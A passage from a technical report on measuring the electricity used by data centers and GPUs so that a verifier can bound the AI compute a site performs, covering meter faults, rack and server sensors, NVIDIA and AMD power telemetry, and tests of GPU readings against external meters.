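Meters inside the site can also record electricity that never passed through the utility's meter. If the example site generated 4 MW with its own turbines, the meters at the UPS outputs would still read 10.2 MW, because the turbines' electricity also passes through the UPSs. The EU annexes also set measuring points for on-site generation. For a cogeneration plant, which produces both electricity and useful heat, operators measure the fuel going in if the plant is part of the data center, or the electricity and heat coming out if it is external. A draft amendment from the European Commission (2026) would include fuels as well as electricity in a site's total energy.

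When the batteries in a UPS discharge, its output exceeds its input, and when they recharge, its input exceeds its output by more than the normal loss. Comparing input and output over a day would show whether the operator had been shifting load, if both meters were accurate enough to detect the difference.

### Common faults in submetering

Many data centers have two independent power systems, each able to carry the full load, an arrangement that SEL, a maker of protective relays, lists as 2N redundancy. Servers normally draw from both sides at once, so at the example site each side's UPSs would deliver about 5.1 MW. Someone who assumes the second side is an idle backup and reads only the first side's meters will miss half the computing.

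Adding up meter readings can also count the same energy twice. SEL describes medium-voltage networks that run in loops so that power can reach a switchboard by more than one route. If a cable brings 12 MW to one switchboard and 6 MW of it continues to the next, the meters on the two incoming cables add up to 18 MW, but the correct total is 12 MW. Finding the correct total requires a diagram that shows which meter is upstream of which, and the switch positions at the time. The guide calls such drawings "notorious for being inaccurate" and recommends checking them on a site visit.

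The clocks in different systems are often out of sync, which is a serious problem for power readings. If a technician reads one side of the UPS system during training, at 5.1 MW, and the other side a few minutes later during a pause, at 1.5 MW, the 6.6 MW sum is not the total load at either time. Spitaels likewise noted that readings at sites with several UPSs need to be nearly simultaneous. Monthly energy totals are barely affected, because a clock that is five minutes off shifts only about 1 MWh of the example site's 8,640 MWh into the wrong month.

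Some switchboards lack the meters specified in their designs. Schirmacher wrote that buyers often downgrade or delete these meters during construction to save money, without the future operators knowing. Adding them later usually means switching off the equipment, although a site with two power systems can switch off one at a time. Spitaels noted that electricians can clip some current transformers around a live cable. According to the guide, a good permanent power meter costs $3,000 to $10,000.

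The easiest mistake is in the meter's settings. A switchboard that feeds 2.7 MW to servers at 480 volts carries about 3,250 amperes, so an installer might fit current transformers that scale 4,000 amperes down to 5. If the installer then enters 3,000 to 5 in the meter, it reads a quarter low and reports about 2 MW, missing 675 kW, which would run 89 servers. Fitting a current transformer backwards on one of the three phases causes a larger error, because that phase subtracts from the total instead of adding to it, and the meter reports a third of the true power.

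A meter's accuracy class doesn't account for either mistake. To catch them, the guide recommends an end-to-end check, in which a technician connects a portable meter alongside the installed one and compares its reading with the number on the operator's screen. Portable meters are accurate to 0.5–2%, so the comparison can't confirm a class 0.2 meter's rating, but it would easily reveal a reading that was 25% too low. To check that the system adds up power into energy correctly, the technician has to leave the portable meter in place and compare the energy totals later.

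## Rack power units and server sensors

Meters downstream of the UPS each cover less equipment, from a group of racks down to a single server. Their readings leave out the cooling plant and most distribution losses, and a verifier can match them to particular machines. The readings still include a server's non-GPU components, which often use about a third of its power.

### Panels, floor PDUs and busways

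Floor PDUs often contain a transformer, and only a meter on the PDU's input includes the transformer's loss. Branch-circuit meters use a small current transformer on the wire leaving each breaker, so one device can measure dozens of circuits separately. On a busway, the meter can go in the tap box that connects a rack's cable.

Large operators read these meters automatically. Ardestani and colleagues describe a system that polls the Meta site's electrical equipment over industrial protocols such as Modbus and BACnet. It polls critical devices as often as every 3 seconds, and the delay is usually less than a second. Panels rated for up to 197.5 kW feed the site's racks directly.

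Built-in PDU meters are typically accurate to a few percent, but separate submeters can be more accurate. In 2020 NEMA published its first standards for certifying submeters, using the utility-meter standards as a starting point (NEMA, 2020). The current editions, NEMA's *Electrical Submeter—General Requirements* and *Electrical Submeter—Active Energy Accuracy*, date from 2025. The accuracy standard covers alternating-current meters rated for up to 1,000 volts, which includes the usual supplies to racks.

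The accuracy on a submeter's label, like that on a revenue meter's, may not include the error of its current transformers. *Application Note* (2017), from the maker of WattNode submeters, explains that a 0.2% meter with 0.3% transformers doesn't necessarily achieve 0.5% overall, because some transformers become less accurate below 10% of their rated current. This is likely to happen on a new busway. If its feeder has 400-ampere transformers and supplies a single 7.6 kW server at 208 volts, it carries only 21 amperes, about 5% of the rating.

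A verifier should ask for the accuracy of the whole metering system. NEMA's standard for current sensors helps because, according to NEMA (2022), it is the first such standard written to work with an energy-metering standard, so a laboratory can certify interchangeable sensors and specify the system's accuracy over its full operating range.

Standards for metering direct current (DC) are less complete. GlobalSpec, a catalog of standards, describes the submeter series as having nine parts, including one on the accuracy of DC meters and one on field testing. NEMA's *All Standards by Product* lists only three of the nine parts. It omits the ones on DC accuracy and field testing, but includes a separate standard for DC energy meters. These gaps will matter more as operators move to 800-volt DC distribution.

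### Metered rack PDUs

A metered rack PDU measures the power entering it, and some models also measure each outlet. Raritan's *PX4-53A8C-C8E7A0 Technical Specifications* give an accuracy of ±0.5% for power and energy at the input and each outlet, and ±1% for the current in each internal branch. HPE advertises ±1% or better at the outlets of its metered PDUs. Vertiv's *Geist Monitored Rack PDU* also has an accuracy of ±1%, and some units have outlet metering.

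If every rack PDU at the example site read 1% low, the readings would miss 95 kW of the 9.5 MW that the servers draw, enough to power about 12 servers. A 5% error at the UPS would be enough for 67 servers. Independent errors would largely cancel across hundreds of PDUs, but errors from a shared design or calibration fault would not.

The PDU sends its readings over the network. Raritan's *PX4 Rack PDUs* lists several protocols, including Modbus, SNMP (common for network equipment) and Redfish (a newer standard for managing servers). Neither Raritan document gives an update rate, and in practice the operator's software sets how often it collects a value.

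The collection rate hardly matters for a monthly total, because the PDU also keeps an energy register. Raritan's register has a resolution of 0.1 kWh, which a 7.6 kW server uses in about 47 seconds, so rounding barely affects the total.

### Power supplies and management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that runs separately from the main processors. Power supplies send it their readings, which the operator can collect over Redfish or an older interface called IPMI, even if the server's operating system isn't running. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a tool for measuring the power that language models use, classifies these interfaces and rack PDUs as coarse-grained sources.

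Some supercomputers have much faster sensors. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes HDEEM, a system from the computer maker Bull, now Atos, which samples the power of a whole server blade 1,000 times a second with an uncertainty of ±2%. It also samples the power supplied to the processors and memory 100 times a second. The measurement runs on the management controller, so it doesn't slow down the user's program, and the user retrieves the data afterwards. HPE's Cray supercomputers also have node power counters.

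Processors also estimate or measure their own energy use. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* reports that Intel's readings are typically within 5–10% of those from external meters. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* relies on earlier work that found a 99% correlation between Intel's readings and measurements at the AC supply. These findings are compatible because a sensor that always reads 10% low can still correlate almost perfectly with the true value. Intel's energy counters overflow and restart, typically every 60 to 100 seconds, so software that reads them less often can miss some of the energy used.

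Adding up component sensor readings also omits fans, power supply losses and anything else without a sensor. A meter on the server's power cord includes all of these.

A verifier also needs to know which side of the power supply a sensor measures, because only an input reading includes the conversion loss. If a verifier mistook the example site's output readings for input readings and subtracted a 5% loss, the estimate would be too low by the power that about 60 servers use.

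### Power shelves

In many newer racks, a shelf of power supplies converts alternating current to direct current for the whole rack and feeds it to a busbar, a shared conductor that powers every server. The servers don't have individual power cords, so their power can't be metered at separate outlets. The power supplies can report the rack's total power, but measuring one server's power requires sensors inside that server.

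Ardestani and colleagues describe how the sensors work in Meta's racks of GB200s, NVIDIA processors that combine CPU cores with GPUs. A metering chip in each power supply samples the incoming voltage and current and sends a value every 100 milliseconds to a signal processor, which averages the values over one second. The operator's software logs the average every few seconds.

The Meta team tested these readings against an oscilloscope on a rack's input and against the meters on the panels that feed several racks. The power supplies consistently read higher than both. The team suggests this may be partly because the instruments average differently and partly because the power supplies are designed to err high, since an underestimate could lead operators to overload a circuit.

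The team corrected for this by taking the 70th percentile of the power supply readings in each minute, which came closest to the panel meters' maximum. That suits Meta's purpose of keeping peaks below the breakers' limits, but the paper doesn't give the resulting error in total energy. If the correction lowered the readings too far, an upper limit on compute estimated from them could fall below the amount actually used, so a verifier would also want the uncorrected data or the panel readings.

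Large racks usually have several power shelves that divide the load. A reading from one of four equally loaded shelves gives a quarter of the rack's power, so a verifier needs the sum of the readings from all four. The shelves' rated capacity doesn't show the rack's power either, because designers include spare shelves. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) lists four 110 kW shelves for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, one of them spare. That leaves 330 kW of usable capacity, while the paper's estimate of the rack's design power is 220 kW.

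### Measurements on eight-GPU H100 servers

In December 2024, Latif and colleagues published some of the first detailed power measurements of an eight-GPU H100 server during AI training. The server, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, was plugged into six outlets of a rack power distribution unit (PDU), and the laboratory's management software collected the PDU's readings over SNMP and Modbus.

| Workload | Median server power | Average GPU utilization | Duration | Energy |
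|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Image classifier, 512 images per step | 4.68 kW | 36% | 26.8 hours | 123 kWh |
| Image classifier, 4,096 images per step | 6.26 kW | 77% | 5.3 hours | 30 kWh |
| Llama 2 language model, 13 billion parameters | 7.92 kW | 93% | 8 hours | 62 kWh |
| Stress test of GPUs | 7.97 kW | 100% | 1 hour | 8 kWh |
| Stress test of GPUs and processors | 8.43 kW | 100% | 1.3 hours | 10.5 kWh |

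The highest reading was 8.48 kW, well below the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. Samples taken a minute apart could have missed short peaks.

Energy use can be a loose measure of computing. The two image classifier runs both trained the same model with 200 passes over the same 50,000 images, so they needed roughly the same number of operations, but the run with small steps used four times as much energy. Its GPUs spent much of the time waiting. An upper limit on computing calculated from its 123 kWh would be at least four times the amount that took place.

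In June 2025 Newkirk and colleagues combined the Brookhaven data with public benchmark results from the company Sustainable Metal Cloud. The company had run training jobs on up to 64 servers and recorded power about every two seconds. Newkirk and colleagues describe the Brookhaven samples as five minutes apart, not one minute. The combined data had 116,646 readings from nine workloads, weighted so that each workload counted equally. The highest average for any workload was 7.79 kW (76% of the rated power), and the highest single reading was 8.76 kW.

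Their preferred model predicts a server's average power from the computation in each training step:

power = 1.86 kW + β × log x / (5.11 + log x)

Here x is the number of FLOP per server in one step, 1.86 kW is the idle power, and β is 6.89 kW for language models and 6.28 kW for image models. The model's energy estimates were wrong by about 11% on average for the workloads used to build it, and by 5.4% for four others. Multiplying the server's rated power by the running time gave an average error of 37%, and doing the same with only the GPUs' rated power gave 27%.

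A verifier can't use this model to infer the amount of computing from measured power. With base-10 logarithms, raising x from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ changes the predicted power by only about 0.2 kW, much less than the model's error. The researchers also left the image run with 36% GPU utilization out of the final fit because it wasn't typical of well-run training. An operator trying to confuse a verifier could produce such runs on purpose.

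The model is more useful for checking whether a declared set of servers explains a site's electricity use. For 2,500 H100 servers training for 90 days, including overhead, Newkirk and colleagues' model predicts 49 GWh, while a calculation from rated power gives 68 GWh. If a verifier accepted 68 GWh as normal for those servers, the operator could run nearly 1,000 more without raising suspicion.

### What a server meter counts besides the GPUs

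An H100's power limit is 700 W, so eight can draw up to about 5.6 kW. The Brookhaven server drew 7.92 kW while training the language model, so at least 2.3 kW, or 29%, went to the main processors, memory, fans and other components. Stressing the processors and memory along with the GPUs added nearly 0.5 kW.

The GPUs' share is much smaller when the server is idle. H100 GPUs in another system drew 72.5 W each at idle. At that rate, eight GPUs would use 0.58 kW, less than a third of the Brookhaven server's 1.86 kW idle draw. A fixed percentage would therefore give wrong estimates of GPU power for a server that alternates between training and waiting.

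A verifier could subtract a minimum power for the other components instead of a percentage. If the 1.28 kW applied to the example site's servers, each 7.6 kW reading would leave at most 6.32 kW for the GPUs, which is closer to the true 4.8 kW but still 32% above it. The subtraction is safe only if the operator can't run the other components on less power, for example by removing the fans and cooling the server another way. An inspection would have to establish this for the particular machines.

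### Rack-scale and liquid-cooled systems

NVIDIA's newer systems connect up to 72 GPUs so closely that a whole rack works as one machine. The most detailed public figures come from Ardestani and colleagues, whose GB200 racks hold 36 GPUs each and work in pairs. They calculated the table's figures to plan the site. These figures don't include the final reduction they applied because components rarely peak at the same time.

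| Component | Planned power | Share of rack |
|---|---|---|
| 36 GPUs with their memory | 34.6 kW | 62% |
| Switches connecting the GPUs | 9.4 kW | 17% |
| 36 processors with main memory | 3.6 kW | 6% |
| Power supply losses | 2.2 kW | 4% |
| Drives, management boards and fans | 1.1 kW | 2% |
| Network cards, optical links and other items | 5.1 kW | 9% |
| Total | 56.0 kW | 100% |

The last item in the breakdown is what remains after subtracting the others, because Meta keeps some component figures confidential.

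With the final reduction, Meta budgeted 49.2 kW for the rack, and the GPUs' 34.6 kW is 70% of that. If the rack drew 49.2 kW and the GPUs 34.6 kW, applying the 62% share would put the GPUs at 30.5 kW, which is 12% too low. An upper limit on compute therefore requires the highest plausible GPU share.

Meta later ran a benchmark on a rack and sampled its power every three seconds. With each GPU limited to 1,020 W, the 70th percentile of the readings came close to the rack's budget. The components' combined full power, 72.1 kW, was far higher. Rated figures therefore overstate the power of rack-scale systems, as they do for H100 servers.

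*Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* uses design figures of 120 kW for NVIDIA's standard 72-GPU rack with GB200 and 135 kW with its successor, GB300. At a maximum of 1,200 W each, the GPUs could account for 86 kW, or 72%, of the GB200 rack's power.

A meter on a computing rack includes the fans of air-cooled servers but leaves out some of the electricity used for liquid cooling. In Meta's rack, liquid cools the chips and most of the other hot components, so fans account for only about 0.3 kW of the rack's planned power. Pumps and larger fans in two separate cooling racks add about 1.6 kW, or 3%.

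Switching to liquid cooling can raise a site's PUE slightly even if total energy use stays the same, because energy moves from the IT side of the calculation to the overhead side. Better cooling may also let the GPUs run faster, as Newkirk and colleagues note, which changes both their power and their efficiency. A verifier shouldn't apply a GPU share measured on air-cooled servers to liquid-cooled ones.

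### Matching the meters to the machines

A UPS meter can show that a hall drew 10 MW, but not which machines drew it. If each rack is metered, an inspector can open a rack, then identify and count the chips that its meter covers. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), a GB300 NVL72 rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays. An inspector who finds 18 full compute trays can attribute the rack's electricity to 72 GPUs of a known model, and use that model's efficiency ceiling instead of the highest ceiling of any chip that might be on the site.

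The chip count also limits how much power the GPUs can draw. The example site's 10,000 H100s can't draw more than about 7 MW, while the server meters read 9.5 MW. A verifier who is confident of the count can use the lower figure, which is only 17% above the GPUs' actual 6 MW. The limit has to be calculated from the chip's maximum power, not the power limit it is set to, because operators can change that setting in software. Meta raised the setting on its GPUs from 960 W to 1,020 W after installing them.

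Extra servers are also easier to notice from rack readings. With five servers to a rack, as at Brookhaven, each of the example site's racks would draw about 38 kW. One more server would raise a rack's reading by 20%, but the site's total UPS reading by less than 0.1%. An operator who wanted to hide a server would have to connect it to a circuit without a meter or falsify the readings.

The verifier can leave racks without accelerators out of the calculation. At the example site, that removes 0.5 MW of network and storage equipment. At Meta's site, the switches that connect the GPU racks account for 8–9% of the 150 MW. Meters on the excluded racks are still useful, because a rack declared as storage that suddenly draws 38 kW needs an explanation. An operator could also move GPUs into an excluded rack after the inspection, so the verifier has to keep metering these racks or seal them.

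To interpret these readings, a verifier has to know which equipment each meter covers. At Brookhaven, a second PDU in the same rack powered the cooling door at the back, so adding the two PDUs' readings would have counted cooling as computing. In a rack with two independent power feeds, however, a verifier has to add both PDUs' readings, as with paired UPSs. Outlet readings also require an accurate list of which outlet powers each server, and a technician can make that list wrong by moving a plug.

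## How a GPU measures and reports its own power

Unlike server and rack meters, the sensors built into a GPU measure the power used by little more than the chip and its memory. Operators don't have to install anything, and many already log the readings to watch for faults and overloaded circuits. These readings are a form of telemetry, which is data a device reports about itself.

Several pieces of hardware and software between a GPU's power sensor and the log can average the readings, delay them or discard most of them, so the logged number is not exactly what the sensor measured.

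### From the circuit board to the log

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took NVIDIA cards apart to find the sensors, then tested more than 70 GPUs to work out what happens to the readings. On an RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card, current from the power connector flows through shunt resistors before it reaches the converters that supply the chip. A shunt resistor has a very small, known resistance, here 5 milliohms, and the voltage across it is proportional to the current. If 10 amperes flow through one, the voltage across it is 0.05 volts. Since the supply is at 12 volts, the power is 12 × 10 = 120 watts. A current-monitor chip on the back of the board measures the voltage across the resistors, and a microcontroller, a tiny processor, sits beside it.

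The researchers found these parts on most cards from the 2012 Kepler generation onward. Cards without them either do not report power or estimate it from how active the chip's circuits are.

The rest of the chain is mostly software. The driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU, makes the readings available through NVML, NVIDIA's programming library for monitoring. The command-line tool nvidia-smi gets its values from NVML. Operators of large fleets usually run DCGM, NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring software, and DCGM Exporter, which publishes the readings for a database to collect.

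| Step | What happens to the reading | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt resistor and current monitor | The current produces a small voltage, which the monitor measures | If the resistance is 2% off, so is every reading |
| Firmware and driver | They average the power over a short window | Brief changes blur or disappear |
| NVML | It returns the most recent value | Asking again too soon returns the same value |
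| nvidia-smi or DCGM | The program asks for a value at its own interval | The value may already be out of date |
| Exporter and database | They store a value every so often | The log omits whatever happened in between |

NVIDIA doesn't publish how the middle of this chain works. Yang and colleagues inferred it by switching GPUs rapidly between high and low power and watching the reported values. However often they queried an A100, NVIDIA's main data center GPU of 2020, the value changed only about every 100 milliseconds. On the older V100, it changed every 20 milliseconds. This interval is called the update period. Each value is an average over a stretch of time called the averaging window, which can be longer or shorter than the update period.

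The driver version affects the length of the window over which a GPU averages its power readings. On gaming and workstation cards of the A100's generation, the window was one second with older drivers and 100 milliseconds with driver version 530. Later drivers offered both. An operator who updates the drivers mid-month can therefore change what the power column in a log means.

The steps also run on separate clocks. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for AMD's chips. A program that asks for a reading gets the last value the driver published, without triggering a new measurement. Unless the program also saves the sensor's timestamp, its log records when the program read the value, not when the sensor measured it. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters for a monthly total, but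 when jobs are short it can cause power to be attributed to the wrong program.

### Average power, instantaneous power and energy

Before 30 March 2023, nvidia-smi had one option for power, `power.draw`. NVIDIA then added `power.draw.average` and `power.draw.instant`. DCGM identifies each quantity by a number and a name. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers* lists three that matter here, all with names starting with `DCGM_FI_DEV_`.

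| Quantity | nvidia-smi option | DCGM field | NVIDIA's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default power reading | `power.draw` | 155, `BOARD_POWER_WATTS` | A one-second average on newer chips, the last measured value on older ones |
| Average power | `power.draw.average` | no separate field among the three | Average for the whole board over the last second |
| Instantaneous power | `power.draw.instant` | 157, `BOARD_POWER_RAW_WATTS` | Last measured power of the whole board |
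| Energy | none of the power options | 156, `TOTAL_ENERGY_CONSUMPTION` | Millijoules used since the driver was last reloaded |

The nvidia-smi documentation defines the default reading. NVIDIA's field list describes field 155 only as "power usage" in watts and gives no averaging period. Many logs still use the names from an older version of NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, `POWER_USAGE` for field 155 and `POWER_USAGE_INSTANT` for field 157. The field numbers haven't changed, so it is safer to match old and new logs by number.

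According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, the one-second average is available on chips of the Ampere generation (2020) and newer, except the GA100, the chip in the A100. The default option, `power.draw`, therefore reports different quantities on the A100 and the H100, two GPUs that many AI data centers own. Yang and colleagues found that it was a one-second average on an H100 but covered only 25 milliseconds on an A100. The "instantaneous" reading on an H100 is also an average over 25 milliseconds, and it updates every 100 milliseconds, so it leaves out three-quarters of the time.

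NVIDIA used to claim in its documentation that readings were accurate to within 5 watts, but the power section of the current manual gives no figure. A reply in *Power consumption measurement with nvidia-smi*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, advised assuming an error of 5% unless NVIDIA specified otherwise. Yang and colleagues later measured an error close to that. A verifier should use the 5% figure, which is 30 W for a GPU drawing 600 W.

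The third quantity, energy, is a running total, like the register in a utility meter. Programs can read it from NVML with `nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption`, but not every GPU has this counter. In *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, a study of the energy saved by reusing training data, Fischetti (2026) found the counter on NVIDIA's T4 and L4 and on the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, but not on the A40 or the RTX 3090. On the Blackwell card, a query through nvidia-smi had wrongly suggested that the counter was missing, and Fischetti found it only by querying NVML directly. An operator who tells a verifier that a GPU has no energy counter could therefore be honestly mistaken.

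Fischetti's software also records whether each energy figure came from the counter, a sum of power samples, or neither. If neither is available, it stores an empty value rather than a zero. That is a sensible rule for any log that a verifier will use, because a column of zeros could mean an idle GPU or a failed reading.

Three features of the counter can cause mistakes:

- It restarts when the driver reloads. On Linux the driver can unload whenever no program is using the GPU, unless the operator turns on a setting called persistence mode. Suppose a GPU at the example site starts the month with its counter at zero and the driver reloads after 20 days. The month-end reading would be 144 kWh, but the GPU used 432. Reading the counter often solves this, because a drop in the total reveals the restart.
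- NVIDIA's documents disagree about when the count starts. NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf*, a guide to a benchmarking tool, describes the same DCGM field as energy "since boot". A driver can reload without a reboot, so the two definitions can give different totals.
- DCGM counts in millijoules (mJ) and the benchmarking tool displays megajoules (MJ). The abbreviations differ only in a capital letter, but the units differ by a factor of a billion.

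### Why two counter readings differ from a reported average

Subtracting one energy reading from the next and dividing by the time between them gives the average power over exactly that interval:

power = (E₂ − E₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The chip or its driver sets the window that a reported power average covers, and that window may include time before the job started. Suppose a GPU idles at 100 W, runs a job at 700 W for one second, and then idles again. A program reads the one-second average power and an ideal energy counter every half second.

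| Time since the job started | What the GPU did in the last half second | Reported one-second average | Power from the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | worked | 400 W | 700 W |
| 1.0 s | worked | 700 W | 700 W |
| 1.5 s | idled | 400 W | 100 W |
| 2.0 s | idled | 100 W | 100 W |

Half a second into the job, the reported average is 400 W because it still includes half a second of idling. It is 400 W again half a second after the job ends, because it still includes half a second of work.

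Multiplying each reading by half a second and adding the results gives 800 joules in either column, because averaging only spreads the energy over a longer time. But if someone counts only the readings taken while the job was running, the reported averages give 550 joules, while the counter gives the correct 700. Missing part of a second at each end is trivial for a training run that lasts weeks. A site that runs many short jobs could undercount its energy use noticeably if it adds up power job by job.

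McDaniel and colleagues made AMD GPUs alternate between one second of work and one second of idling. The reported average on the MI250X, the GPU in the Frontier supercomputer, took a few seconds to follow a change from idle to full power, so it never reached either level. Power calculated from the energy counter followed the changes within milliseconds.

Calculating power from an energy counter requires accurate timestamps as well as accurate energy readings. A 1-millisecond error in the measured interval changes the result by about 10% over 10 milliseconds, but by only about 0.003% over 30 seconds. If the counter is read more often than it updates, the calculated power shows runs of zeros followed by spikes.

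### Polling intervals and lost detail

By default, the software reports power much less often than the sensors update. The monitoring mode of nvidia-smi and the equivalent DCGM command both print a new line every second. Each program that requests a field from DCGM sets how often that field is refreshed. DCGM Exporter, which feeds most long-term logs, collects values every 30 seconds by default. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* calls that too infrequent for detailed benchmarking and sets the interval to 33 milliseconds. On an A100 or H100, that would record most values about three times, because the sensor updates every 100 milliseconds.

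Few operators would log a whole site at 33-millisecond intervals. Over 30 days, that would produce about 79 million values per GPU for each quantity, compared with 86,400 when polling every 30 seconds.

A log of infrequent power readings can be badly wrong even if the sensor is perfect. Suppose a GPU draws 700 W for 20 seconds, then 100 W for 10 seconds while the job saves data, and repeats this all month. Its true average is 500 W. A program that polls it every 30 seconds always reads it at the same point in the cycle, so the log shows either a steady 700 W, which is 40% too high, or a steady 100 W, which is 80% too low. This is aliasing, a false pattern that appears when a signal changes faster than a program samples it.

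Across a whole site, the errors partly cancel if servers poll their GPUs at unrelated times. At the example site, about two-thirds of the 1,250 servers would then poll during the working phase, and the site total would typically be within 2% of the true value. If every server polled at the same moment, the errors would not cancel, because the GPUs in a large training run work and wait at the same times.

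Energy counters avoid the problem. In the example, the counter rises by 15,000 joules in every 30-second cycle, an average of 500 W no matter when in the cycle the program reads it. The log still doesn't show that the GPU alternated between working and waiting, but the total is right. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, calculated power this way for 208 H100s in a university cluster over four weeks, recording data only once a minute.

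This works only if the counter adds up energy continuously, not just during brief samples. Wassermann and colleagues describe NVIDIA's counter as continuous, and Fischetti describes it as integrating in hardware. NVIDIA's definition of the field doesn't cover how the chip computes the total. If an H100 computed the total from the same 25-millisecond readings it uses for instantaneous power, the counter would have the same gaps. Only a test against an external meter can rule that out.

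A verifier also has to check that the operator is logging the energy counter. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, operators can choose which fields the exporter collects. If they leave out field 156, the energy totals may not be available later.

### Board, GPU or module

NVIDIA defines its ordinary power readings as covering the "entire board", which includes the GPU chip, its memory and the converters on the board, but not the server's main processors, network cards or fans. In Fischetti's test of a server with one busy GPU, starting the job raised the server's power by 349 W and the GPU's own reading by 270 W, so the GPU's reading left out about 80 W of the increase.

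The boundary is less clear on chips that combine a GPU with an ordinary processor. NVIDIA's GH200 puts a Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100, in one package with a 72-core Grace processor. Yang and colleagues noticed that the GH200's instantaneous power reading was always higher than its average reading, even under a steady load, when the two should agree. They then loaded the processor alone, the GPU alone and both together. The average reading responded only to the GPU, while the instantaneous reading responded to both, so it apparently covered the whole package and probably the main memory too.

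This mistake is harmless when setting an upper limit on compute, but it could lead a verifier to take the gap between the two readings as a sign of tampering. It could also lead them to subtract a separate processor reading from the average, which would understate GPU power.

NVIDIA's current manual lists power readings for the "module" separately from those for the GPU. The module includes the GPU, a supported NVIDIA processor and other components that use power, and its readings are available on data center products of the Hopper generation and newer. DCGM reports module power in field 1133 and processor power in field 1130, but NVIDIA warns that some GPUs and drivers may not support every field DCGM lists. The newer labels don't establish that the GH200's readings have been fixed, so an operator would have to repeat the test on the driver in use.

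The manual also has readings for GPU memory alone. The board figure already includes that memory, so adding the two would count it twice.

NVIDIA defines the power fields the same way for Blackwell as for Hopper, the generation before it. Its definition of average power covers "Ampere (except GA100) or newer devices" and its definition of module power covers Hopper and newer, so both would also apply to Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But NVIDIA doesn't give the averaging window of the instantaneous reading for any chip, and Yang and colleagues didn't test any generation after Hopper. The 25-millisecond window they measured on the H100 may not apply to newer GPUs.

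In NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, two GPUs typically share one processor, and the manual's definition of a module doesn't cover how to count a shared processor. If each GPU's module reading included the whole processor, adding up the readings would count each processor twice. Meta planned 3.6 kW for 36 processors and their memory, so the double count would add about 3% to the power of a 120 kW rack.

### AMD's equivalents

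AMD is replacing its command-line tool, rocm-smi, with amd-smi. On the MI250X, rocm-smi reports a running average of power over a window that AMD doesn't document. The MI300A, which combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package, has a faster "current" power reading, but in McDaniel and colleagues' tests, even that took about half a second to follow a change from idle to full power.

A power log can mix current and average readings. NVIDIA's benchmarking tool, which also supports AMD GPUs, records an AMD GPU's current power if it is available and its average power if it isn't, and stores both under the same name. The tool's guide warns users not to compare NVIDIA and AMD readings without checking how each vendor defines them.

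AMD's energy counters are more useful. They update every millisecond, and a program multiplies the counter's value by its resolution in microjoules to get energy. Software may read them more slowly. McDaniel and colleagues tried to collect a value every millisecond, but reading 24 sensors on each server took longer than that, and on the MI250X they missed changes in power that lasted less than about 4 milliseconds. The energy total still includes those changes because the counter keeps adding between readings.

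Power readings are harder to attribute to individual components on these chips. An MI250X contains two dies that software treats as separate accelerators, but its sensors report one figure for the whole package. A log that assigned that figure to each die would count the package's energy twice. On the MI300A, the reading includes the CPU cores and memory as well as the GPU, and AMD's tool doesn't separate them.

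AMD and NVIDIA also measure power at different points. The shunt resistors that Yang and colleagues found on an NVIDIA board come before the converters, so the readings include the converters' losses. According to McDaniel and colleagues, AMD's sensors are inside the chip package, after a large step down in voltage, so their readings leave out those losses. Frontier's servers also have sensors before that step, and power calculated from AMD's energy counters was consistently about 9% lower than those sensors measured.

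A verifier has to use the same measuring point for the energy and for the efficiency ceiling. If the verifier calculates the ceiling from power entering the board but multiplies it by energy that AMD's sensors measured inside the package, the limit on compute will be about 9% too low, and an honest operator could appear to have exceeded it.

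## Tests of GPU power readings against external meters

Researchers check a GPU's power readings by comparing them with those from an external meter. This is easiest with cards that plug into a slot, because the meter can go on the card's power supply. The GPUs in most large AI servers are modules on a shared circuit board, with no cables of their own, so a tester usually has to meter the whole server and subtract the power used by everything else.

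The best-known result of these tests is that the A100 and H100 measure their power draw only a quarter of the time. This can make the reading for a one-second program very inaccurate, but it has little effect on a month's total. An error of a few percent shared by every GPU would affect that total much more, and researchers know less about such errors.

### The Oxford experiments

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, published the widest set of tests in December 2023 and revised the paper a year later. Their GPUs came from 12 hardware generations and included ten A100s and ten H100s. On the 20 GPUs they had physical access to, they could also use an external meter, a $60 device that measures the power going into the card. The device's own software delivers only ten values a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a rival meter.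 The Oxford team therefore wrote a logger that recorded 5,000 a second, which gave them 500 meter readings for every new value from an A100.

The team also needed a load whose power they could control. Their program makes the GPU double a number, add two, halve the result and subtract one, which gives back the original number, so the GPU can repeat the sequence any number of times. Running time was exactly proportional to the number of repetitions, so they could choose how long the GPU stayed busy. They set the power level by choosing how many of the chip's processing blocks took part, and they let the GPU idle between bursts. The resulting power draw is a square wave, which looks like a row of rectangles on a graph.

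The steady-load test used an RTX 3090 gaming card, run eight times at each of seven levels, from idle to every block of the chip busy. The card's readings rose almost perfectly linearly with the meter's, but the slope wasn't exactly one, so the error grew in proportion to the power. For most of the cards metered, the error was within ±5%. At 700 W, 5% is 35 W, seven times the ±5 W that NVIDIA used to claim.

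The team attributes the error mainly to the shunt resistors, whose resistance varies within a manufacturing tolerance. They found no pattern by model or manufacturer, even though they compared five RTX 3090s. A user can therefore trust the readings to show which of two programs uses more power on the same GPU, but not on different GPUs if the difference is only a few percent.

### How the team found the missing 75 milliseconds

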